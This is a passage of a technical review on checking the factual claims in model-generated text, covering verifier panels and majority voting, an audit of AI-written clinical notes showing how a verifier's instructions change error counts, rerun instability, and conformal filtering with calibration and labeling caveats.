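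The best panel member varied by dataset. A designer without labeled examples can't know which verifier to pick, and a panel reduces the effect of a bad pick. It can also reduce the effect of a model's preference for its own answers. In one test by Verga and colleagues, models got their most inflated scores when they graded themselves. The gaps between automatic and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

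How much a panel dilutes one verifier's error depends on its acceptance rule. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that when a panel averages its members' scores, one judge that fails in a consistent direction can pull the average away from the truth, whatever the panel's size. Suppose two verifiers give a claim a 30% probability of being supported, and a third always gives 100%. The average is 53%, so a system with a 50% threshold accepts the claim. The median is 30%, so a system that used the median would reject it, as would a majority vote. *RoPoLL* recommends combination rules that resist such outliers, but these rules don't help when most of the panel shares the error.

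*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tests a task closer to claim checking than Kohli's inference problems. Seven models, each with three different prompts, decided whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as a color or a weight. The mean error correlation was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority vote still beat every individual judge, matching the reference labels 95.0% of the time, while accuracy varied from 76% to 93% between models. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, and one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

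However, the reference labels are biased toward the majority. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review whenever the majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the 12,726 products. On those products, the majority was automatically scored as right and any judge that disagreed with it as wrong. An expert decided the other 1,416 cases, and the majority was right in only 786 of them (55.5%). The majority's lead over the best single judge may therefore be smaller than it appears, or absent.

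An audit gives firmer support for unanimous verdicts. An expert reviewed 400 of the products on which the majority had agreed with the original label and overturned 12 of those verdicts, but none of the 100 on which all 21 judges agreed. With 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%, but that is much lower than the 9.1% in Kohli's test. Whether a product description gives the color is a clear-cut question, while people disagreed on many of Kohli's sentences. Claims from a generated text probably fall between the two, since some state a date and others paraphrase an argument.

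Giving panel members different evidence can help more than using different models. In Kohli's test every member read the same two sentences, and in Ji's every copy had the same passage, so no member could supply a fact that the others lacked. Changing the evidence can also change how much the members' errors overlap. By Kohli's formula, the three small models in the JuryProbe test were worth 1.8 independent votes when they judged false SciFact claims from memory, and 2.5 when they were given the scientific abstract.

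## How the verifiers' instructions change the count: an audit of AI-written clinical notes

A panel's verdicts also depend on what its instructions count as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in an August 2026 audit of AI scribes, products that turn a medical consultation into a clinical note. Changing the instructions while keeping the same model and evidence raised the share of claims accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%.

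Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI applications. Sebastian Fox is its chief executive, according to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. The audit neither tested nor used a Composo product. Still, a company that sells evaluation software stands to benefit from a finding that error rates need careful scrutiny.

### Checking allegations of error

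Three commercial AI scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved real patients. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then compared each note with the transcript 12 times, looking for one type of error in each of 11 passes and for any other errors in the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.

The panel judged these 5,898 candidate claims. One was that a note recorded a heart tracing as done when the transcript shows that the clinic had yet to arrange it. Each claim the panel accepts counts as a confirmed error in a note. A false acceptance therefore adds an error that the scribe didn't make, and a false rejection leaves a real error out of the count.

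Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each judged every candidate using the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to refute a candidate if they could defensibly do so. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided, which gives the same result as a majority vote of all three.

Both models accepted 423 candidates and both rejected 4,663. They split on the other 812, and GPT-5.4 accepted 195 of those. That made 618 accepted errors (10.5% of the candidates), and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination. In another note, a patient whose name was inaudible was called "Gemzar," a brand of chemotherapy drug.

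Claude was judging its own proposals, but it wasn't lenient with them. It rejected 90.6%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5.

The panel could not count errors that none of the searches had found, and some of those were probably omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same researchers gave model judges pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

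### What clinicians thought of the rejected candidates

Two clinicians judged samples of accepted and rejected candidates, mixed together without labels. One was a physician who is an author of the audit and designed its method. The other had no part in the study.

| | Accepted candidates judged real | Rejected candidates judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

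The rejected candidates came from a group of 1,697, about a third of all rejections, that the panel had rated highly important.

The clinicians could endorse both sets because the models could reject a candidate without finding the allegation false. The models were instructed to reject a candidate if they could explain it as a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention or a justified inference, if it was clinically immaterial, or if they were uncertain. The clinicians only had to judge whether the candidate was a genuine documentation failure.

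In one case, a clinician explained the warning signs of meningitis, including a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. The note recorded that the patient had such a rash, but the patient's rash did fade. Both models rejected this candidate error, while the independent clinician judged it real and gave it the highest severity grade.

Fox and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 reread 40 rejected allegations of omission and classify the reasons for rejection. It judged 17 of the omissions immaterial and 9 not required in that kind of note. In 10 cases it found the fact elsewhere in the note, and in only one case had the transcript never contained the fact. It judged the other three to be real omissions that the panel should have accepted. The breakdown is rough because GPT-5.5 had voted on these allegations itself, but it suggests that few of them were false.

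By the clinicians' standard, the panel missed more errors than it found. All nine sampled candidates were real errors, so the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is 66%. At that rate, the whole group of 1,697 would contain about 1,100 real errors, compared with the 618 candidates the panel accepted.

The samples are too small and too one-sided to settle whether that standard is right. The two clinicians judged 45 of 46 candidates real. Neither sample included invented errors, so a clinician who judged every candidate real would have produced almost the same table. Two of the four rejected candidates that the independent clinician saw were about the same exchange on medication. Even for accepted candidates, the intervals run from 77% to 99% for the physician author and from 76% to 100% for the independent clinician.

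In another test, the physician author judged whether the study should have counted ten omissions that the panel had rejected. The physician called eight of the rejections fair and abstained on the other two. The question's wording may not explain why the two tests gave different results, because the candidates were also of a different kind and eight of the ten came with only part of the note. Readers would have had a very different impression of the panel's rejections if Fox and colleagues had published only one of the tests.

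### One model under two instructions

For the controlled comparison, Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidates in total. They gave each candidate to Claude Opus 5 again with the same evidence and settings, but with a lenient instruction to accept the candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable. The other rows of the table come from the panel's earlier votes.

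| Verifier and instruction | Candidates accepted | Share accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, Claude accepted 902 candidates that it had rejected before and rejected none that it had accepted. Random variation between runs would have moved some verdicts in each direction, so the instruction must account for nearly all of the change.

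Changing the instruction changed the share of accepted candidates by 69.7 percentage points. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction changed it by 8.4 points and doubled the share of notes with an accepted error. Adding GPT-5.5 and the tiebreak to Claude changed it by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

That last figure depends on the starting point. If the designers had started with GPT-5.5 and then added Claude and GPT-5.4 as the tiebreaker, the number of accepted candidates would have fallen from 230 to 134, and the share of flagged notes would have halved. The panel's count is close to Claude's because GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude in 531 of the 812 split votes in the full audit. The panel therefore limited the influence of GPT-5.5, which accepted more candidates than Claude, but nobody knows which of the two models was more accurate.

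Voting can't correct for a bias caused by an instruction that every verifier shares. Ji's debate roles gave copies of one model different things to look for, but telling every verifier to refute the reported errors makes them all more likely to reject one. Models from different companies will then reject many of the same real errors.

The two instructions probably differ more than most real prompts do, because Fox and colleagues chose a very demanding standard and a very relaxed one. The lenient instruction changed both what counted as an error and how sure Claude had to be, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. For example, the lenient instruction explicitly covered documentation practice, and Claude accepted 88.5% of the candidates about text under the wrong heading, compared with 4.3% for the strict panel. Claude had also proposed every candidate, so part of the 79.0% may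 be Claude agreeing with itself once it no longer had to look for objections.

The instruction also affected comparisons between the scribes. Under the strict panel, the share of candidates accepted was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.16 times as high, and a different scribe was worst.

### Other rates that depend on the checker

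A strict instruction lowers the error count when verifiers judge allegations of error, as they did in this audit. It raises the count when they judge a note's statements directly, because they reject more statements. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) reported a case of the second effect in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

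Vachhani and colleagues had a model check notes on 100 consultations. When its instructions were to flag anything that the transcript didn't state explicitly, it flagged 35.2% of claims on average. When it could accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, it flagged 9.1%. The second version could also consult medical reference material, so the drop may not be due to the instructions alone. Human annotators flagged 10.4%, and the researchers treat the close match as support for the lenient version. But, as with FActScore's automatic version, similar totals don't mean that the model and the humans flagged the same claims.

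Verifiers can also differ in strictness even when they are about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations that each verifier rated as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

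On 208 claims with human labels, the most lenient verifier accepted 90% of the supported claims and 46% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted 25% and 3%. Yet the two ranked supported claims above unsupported ones about equally well, with AUROC scores of 0.88 and 0.90. They differed mainly in their threshold for accepting a claim. If several such verifiers rank claims in much the same order, a majority vote applies the threshold of the verifier of middle strictness.

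One checker produced all the rates on Vectara's leaderboard, so they can be compared with each other but not with rates from a different checker.

### Running the same check twice

Verdicts can change even when the instruction doesn't. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had compiled from them. Cochran registered the hypotheses and main analysis in May 2026, and later added a check of individual claims that wasn't part of that plan. In this check, GPT-5.4 judged whether the passages an answer cited supported each of its claims.

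When Cochran repeated the same requests in September, 14% of the verdicts on the retrieval system changed (19 of 132), as did 10% of those on the wiki (24 of 241). The overall share of supported claims changed much less, rising from 18.9% to 22.7% for retrieval and from 40.2% to 41.5% for the wiki. The first run recorded only the model's general name, not its exact version, so an update to GPT-5.4 may have caused some of the changes.

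Single verdicts also changed more than totals in tests where a model picked the better of two answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a rerun changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero. It gave inconsistent verdicts on ten of the pairs, but the same competing model won overall every time.

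The verdicts that change are the borderline ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes five runs of the decision model Jev on the same answers to chemistry questions. Jev changed its verdict on about 3% of the items, and its average probability for each of those items was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

A single run may therefore be enough to estimate a rate, but the list of claims it flags is less dependable. The majority verdict across several runs is steadier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 11 runs are needed for a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. Fox and colleagues ran their panel only once, with randomness switched on, so they can't say how many of the 618 accepted errors a second run would confirm.

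Repeating a run doesn't reveal an error that occurs in every run. Cochran's script had cut each cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. This truncation affected 128 of the 132 claims from the retrieval system and none from the wiki, whose passages were short. With the full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts (43%) changed, and the share of supported claims rose from 18.9% to 53.8%, which moved the retrieval system from far behind the wiki to ahead of it.

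A comparison with human judgments revealed the mistake. Two annotators agreed with each other on 94 of 100 claims, but GPT-5.4 agreed with one of them on only 54 and with the other on 50. After the correction, these numbers rose to 69 and 65. In nearly all the remaining disagreements, the annotators labeled the claim supported and GPT-5.4 labeled it partly supported.

Counting partial support can change which system looks better. Retrieval leads the wiki by 53.8% to 41.5% when only full support counts, but the wiki leads by 92.5% to 84.9% when partial support also counts.

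### What to publish with an error rate

An error rate describes the checker as well as the text it checked. To interpret one, a reader needs to know:

- the full instruction, including how it treats minor errors, reasonable inferences and partial support, and what verifiers should do when they are unsure;
- the exact model versions and settings, the acceptance rule, and how each verifier voted on its own;
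- the evidence as the verifiers received it, after any shortening;
- how the claims were found and filtered, since Claude's importance rating removed 7,780 candidates that nobody checked afterward;
- what one unit of the count is, because the 618 accepted errors correspond to about 265 distinct mistakes by one method of grouping and 352 to 529 by another;
- how people judged samples of both accepted and rejected claims, ideally with some claims known to be false mixed in;
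- how many verdicts changed when the same check ran again.

Fox and colleagues published their audit's instructions, model versions, verdicts and code, along with all 618 accepted errors and the matching quotations from the transcripts. They withheld the product names and the scribes' notes, citing the products' terms of service for the notes. Outsiders therefore can't check a verdict against the note, but they can run the same procedure on other notes, with a stricter or more lenient instruction. The original run cost about $530 in model calls.

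## Setting the acceptance threshold to a chosen error rate: conformal filtering with several models

Conformal filtering lets the user choose how often a response may still contain a false claim after checking, then uses a set of labeled responses to determine how high a claim must score to stay in. In the clinical-note audit, the wording of an instruction determined how strict the verifiers were, with no way to predict the resulting error rate. JuryProbe also used labeled claims to set up its checks, but it did not guarantee a chosen error rate.

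### From labeled responses to a threshold

Conformal prediction is an older statistical technique for putting a limit on the error rate of any model's output. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to generated text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split each labeled response into claims and give each claim a score, where a higher score means that the claim is more likely to be true.
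2. Find each response's safe threshold, the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the highest score of any false claim in the response, or 0 if it has none.
3. Sort the *n* safe thresholds and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
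4. In new responses, remove every claim that does not score above this value.

Suppose that 19 labeled responses have these safe thresholds:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.63, 0.66, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.93

For an error rate of 10%, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest value, 0.80. The table applies this threshold and those for two other error rates to invented scores for the five claims about the Suez Canal.

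| Claim | Score | 20% error (threshold 0.70) | 10% error (threshold 0.80) | 5% error (threshold 0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea | 0.97 | kept | kept | kept |
| It opened in 1869 | 0.92 | kept | kept | removed |
| Egypt nationalized it in 1956 | 0.88 | kept | kept | removed |
| A company founded by de Lesseps built it | 0.74 | kept | removed | removed |
| Ships pass through three locks (false) | 0.61 | removed | removed | removed |

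An error rate of 1% would require the 20th smallest of 19 values. No such value exists, so the filter would have to remove everything.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new response comes from the same source as the 19 labeled ones, its own safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It falls within the first 18 places 90% of the time, and the filter then removes all its false claims. This holds whatever the quality of the scores, though random scores would meet the target only by removing nearly all the claims.

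Mohri and Hashimoto tested the procedure on GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by counting how many of five further GPT-4 answers contained it, much as SelfCheckGPT does. On biographies, filtering raised the share of responses without a false claim from less than a third to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 percentage points when they removed a quarter of the claims on search-engine questions or a tenth on mathematics problems.

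### What the guarantee covers

A filtered response is "clean" if it contains no false claim. In studies of conformal filtering, "coverage" means the share of responses that are clean, although elsewhere in claim checking it means the share of claims accepted.

A 90% target means that 90% of responses contain no false claims, not that 90% of the remaining claims are true. For example, a filter could remove every claim from 90 of 100 responses and leave one true and one false claim in each of the other 10. It would meet the target because an empty response contains no false claims, but half of the claims it kept would be false.

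Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report a milder case of this. They filtered GPT-4o-mini's answers to search-engine questions. When they raised the target from 80% to 95%, the share of kept claims that were supported fell from 87.1% to 82.1%.

A designer who cares about single claims can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those kept. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this rate. Earlier methods couldn't guarantee a limit on it because a stricter threshold can raise the rate by removing true claims and leaving a false one. On medical questions, the new method kept the rate within the chosen limit and retained more true claims than existing methods did. Its guarantee also assumes that replacing one labeled example would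 barely change the result.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labeled responses. A designer has only one set, and a small set can give a bad threshold. With 19 labeled responses and a 90% target, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold will leave a false claim in more than one response in five. With 1,500, the share of responses without false claims would nearly always be within two percentage points of the target.

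### Three models and a running product

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee et al., 2026) combines this kind of calibration with a panel of models. Its system, MACI, gives Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 the original prompt and each claim, but no source, and each model estimates the probability that the claim is true. MACI then takes a weighted average of the three probabilities, using weights chosen on labeled responses to let through as few false claims as possible while still passing most true ones.

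MACI also replaces the fixed threshold for each claim with a limit on the product of the scores. It sorts a response's claims from the highest score to the lowest, multiplies the scores one by one, and keeps claims while the product stays above the limit. With the canal scores, the product is 0.97 after one claim, 0.89 after two, 0.79 after three and 0.58 after four, so a limit of 0.75 would keep three claims.

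The product of the scores accounts for how errors accumulate in a long answer. If ten claims each have a score of 0.88, a fixed threshold of 0.80 keeps them all. But if the scores are accurate and the errors independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 28%. Requiring a product of at least 0.75 would keep just two of them.

Real scores are neither accurate nor independent, so MACI sets the limit from labeled responses, as before. A random draw sometimes lets one more claim through, which brings the share of clean responses closer to the target. MACI can therefore remove a claim from an answer in one run and keep it in another.

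In an appendix, Noh and colleagues describe their code differently, saying that it starts with the lowest-scoring claims and multiplies their probabilities of being false. Calibration should make either version meet the target, but the argument that the rule keeps as many claims as possible applies only to the first version.

The tests used 2,000 responses from each of three datasets, with 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing. MedLFQA contains medical answers with about 17 claims each, WikiBio contains biographies with about 27, and ExpertQA contains answers to specialists' questions with about six. MACI's share of clean responses was within one percentage point of the target in all nine combinations of dataset and target. The table shows the average share of claims MACI kept.

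| Dataset | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 71% | 50% | 30% |
| WikiBio | 43% | 25% | 13% |
| ExpertQA | 45% | 15% | 10% |

The 15% for ExpertQA may be a misprint, since MACI kept 21% or 22% of claims in each of the three subject areas that make up the dataset. At the 95% target, it kept 10% of claims. The answers average six claims each, so at least some of them, and probably many, must have been left with none.

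Without strict filtering, few long answers were free of false claims. On WikiBio, a SelfCheckGPT-style filter with an ordinary cutoff kept 97% of the claims, and only 12% of the filtered biographies had no false claims.

### What the ensemble adds

Noh and colleagues compared MACI with Mohri and Hashimoto's procedure and with a 2024 method by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the threshold to features of each response. In one comparison, all the methods scored each claim by how often it recurred in repeated answers. This separates the effect of MACI's product rule from that of its panel. The table shows the share of claims kept on MedLFQA at the 90% target. The risk groups come from an index of warning signs in the text, such as length, numbers and words like "always."

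| Method | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto's rule, repeated-answer score | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues' rule, repeated-answer score | 41% | 39% | 22% |
| MACI's rule, repeated-answer score | 49% | 46% | 36% |
| MACI's rule, three models' weighted scores | 52% | 46% | 41% |

The product rule kept 7 to 14 points more than the method of Cherian and colleagues, and the three models added between 0 and 5 points. The gain from the three models may not come from their number, because the last row also uses a different kind of score. Noh and colleagues also ran a more direct test, which they present only as charts. In that test, a plain average of three models kept a larger share of claims than one model did, and using MACI's weights increased the share further.

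This comparison may understate how well Mohri and Hashimoto's procedure can work. At an 80% target, it kept 2% of the claims in WikiBio, compared with about half in its original test on biographies. The two tests differ in the model that wrote the text and in the labels, and Noh and colleagues don't explain the gap.

When verifiers share errors, a vote lets false claims through, whereas a conformal filter discards more true ones. The shared errors give some false claims high scores, so calibration on the labeled responses raises the threshold until few responses contain a false claim. This keeps the share of responses with no false claims on target, but the filter also removes every true claim that scores below the new threshold. A panel with more independent errors would therefore let the filter keep more true claims.

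### Thresholds for groups and for single prompts

A single threshold can meet its target on average while missing it for one kind of question. With Mohri and Hashimoto's procedure at an 80% target, 84% of low-risk medical answers were clean but only 73% of high-risk ones were. MACI calculates weights and a threshold for each group separately, so its guarantee holds within each group. On MedLFQA, the risk groups came within one percentage point of all three targets.

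Each group needs its own labeled responses. When Noh and colleagues divided the data into 24 groups, the share of clean responses in each group averaged close to the target over 100 runs but varied widely from run to run. Merging similar groups reduced this variation but weakened the guarantee.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) adjust the threshold without predefined groups. They use part of the labeled data to train a small neural network that predicts a suitable threshold from the prompt, and the rest to set a correction that preserves the overall guarantee. The scores come from the generating model's probabilities for its own words, not from a panel of verifiers.

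The test covered eight subjects, with 300 responses each and a target of 80% clean responses. With a single threshold, 65% of Gemma-3 12B's responses about artworks were clean, compared with 88% of those about movies. With adjusted thresholds, the figures were 81% and 80%. The average distance from the target across subjects fell from 6.45 points to 0.85 for Gemma and from 3.60 to 0.87 for Mistral 7B, but results for individual subjects varied more between random splits of the data.

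The adjustment redistributed the losses without reducing them much. For Mistral, the filter kept an average of 3.73 claims per response, up from 3.66. It still removed 82% of the correct claims, a very large loss given that the target allows a false claim in one response out of five.

### How the scorer, prompt and reference matter

Because calibration fixes the share of clean responses, a better scoring method lets the filter keep more claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared scoring methods on biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. The models used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), writing their answers from a supplied reference text.

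When the scoring model also received the reference, the filter kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. Asking for a number between 0 and 1 worked better than asking for yes or no, as expected, since a yes-or-no score gives the filter almost nothing to rank. Averaging five scores from the same model also helped consistently, while step-by-step reasoning and highlighting the evidence did not.

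Larger scoring models weren't reliably better. Results improved with size among Llama models but not among SmolLM2 models, and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter one. A small model trained only to judge whether a text supports a statement matched or beat the language models on biographies, but the language models kept more of the true claims on mathematics.

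Chen and colleagues report a more than hundredfold saving from the small model, but their estimates for a single call are 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b and 67-fold compared with Qwen3-8B. The hundredfold figure is consistent with these estimates only if the language model scores each claim several times, as it does when the system averages five scores.

None of these tests combined different models. The results suggest that a designer should first give one scorer the source and ask it for a numerical score, since both changes cost less than adding verifiers.

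### When new text differs from the labeled examples

The guarantee fails if new responses are harder than the labeled ones. Noh and colleagues tested this by calibrating MACI on medical answers that looked mostly accurate and applying it to answers that looked more error-prone. Only 65% to 77% of answers were clean at the 80% target, depending on the risk group, and 82% to 88% were clean at the 90% target.

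They then gave more weight to the labeled answers that most resembled the new ones in length and in how consistent the repeated answers were. At the 90% target, this raised the shares to between 89% and 94%. The share of claims kept fell from 57% to 35% in the low-risk group and from 55% to 27% in the medium-risk group, but hardly fell in the high-risk group. Noh and colleagues nevertheless describe the share kept as comparable.

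Changing the model can also break the guarantee. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on the GPT-4 responses that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled, then applied them to responses from smaller open models. The share of clean responses often fell below the target, most sharply on mathematics. Some scorers seemed to meet the target with one model but missed it with another. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because people labeled the GPT-4 responses and a language model labeled the new ones.

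In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of clean responses dropped steeply as replacements increased. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A designer wouldn't normally know the right proportion in advance, and the guarantee still failed when the calibration data contained too few false claims.

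### How often nothing useful remains

Because an empty answer counts as clean, Chen and colleagues propose also reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim and the share that keep enough correct information to answer the question. They present most of their results as charts. Rehman and Yeh give exact numbers for a harder kind of retrieval, in which the system searches up to three times and bases each new query on what it has already found.

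Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini each answered 60 questions from three datasets. Without filtering, between 55.6% and 76.0% of responses were fully supported. At the 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% were, but few of them still said anything:

| Model and dataset | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 93.5% | 90.8% |
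| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 96.9% | 95.1% |

For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, more than a quarter of the non-empty answers still contained an unsupported claim, despite the 95% target. The target applies to all questions, including the nine in ten that got no answer, but users see only the non-empty answers.

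The study's design explains some of these losses. Each threshold came from only 30 labeled responses. At a 95% target, *k* = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the filter used the highest of the 30 safe thresholds, which a single high-scoring error could set. The score was also crude, since it measured how close a claim was in meaning to a retrieved document and how close that document was to the question. A claim with the wrong date is about as close to the document as one with the right date, so the two get similar scores.

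Lower targets left much more text. With a target of 80%, GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions kept 44.7% of their claims, and 64.6% of the answers kept at least one claim. Before choosing a target, a designer could therefore try several on labeled responses and see how many answers keep at least one claim.

### Whose labels set the threshold

These methods depend on claims labeled true or false, and a language model often does the labeling. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the claims in MedLFQA and WikiBio by comparing them with a reference answer or with Wikipedia passages. Of the datasets in the MACI study, only ExpertQA has labels from human specialists. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers and to label the claims, so it may have labeled its own false claims as true.

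Mohri and Hashimoto answer this objection in a footnote, saying that the guarantee holds for any definition of support, including an automated checker's verdict, as long as the same definition is used throughout. This is mathematically correct, but when a checker's verdict defines support, the user gets a guarantee about that verdict. On WikiBio, for example, MACI's 90% target means that 90% of biographies contain no claim that GPT-3.5-Turbo would have labeled unsupported.

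Small labeling errors add up over a whole response. Suppose 90% of filtered responses are clean according to the labels, each keeps five claims, and 2% of the claims labeled true are false. If those errors are independent, only 0.9 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 81% of responses are actually clean.

Chen and colleagues compared the labels from their labeler, GPT-5-nano, with those of two graduate students on 200 claims. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model labels about as well as a person. But the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, so a guarantee that a response contains no false claim depends heavily on who judges the claims. Disagreement is probably rarer on the high-scoring claims that a filter keeps.

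The effect of labeling errors also depends on their direction. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on 40 claims and found that in most disagreements, GPT-4o had labeled a correct claim as incorrect. Such mistakes raise the threshold, so the filter removes more true claims but doesn't let more false ones through. Labeling false claims as correct lowers the threshold and lets more of them through, and 40 claims are too few to show how often GPT-4o does that.

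Labeling by hand is feasible because setting a threshold takes far fewer examples than training a model. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled all 150 of their responses themselves, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. The small sample made their results more variable. When they repeatedly split each set of 50 in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the share of clean responses had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.
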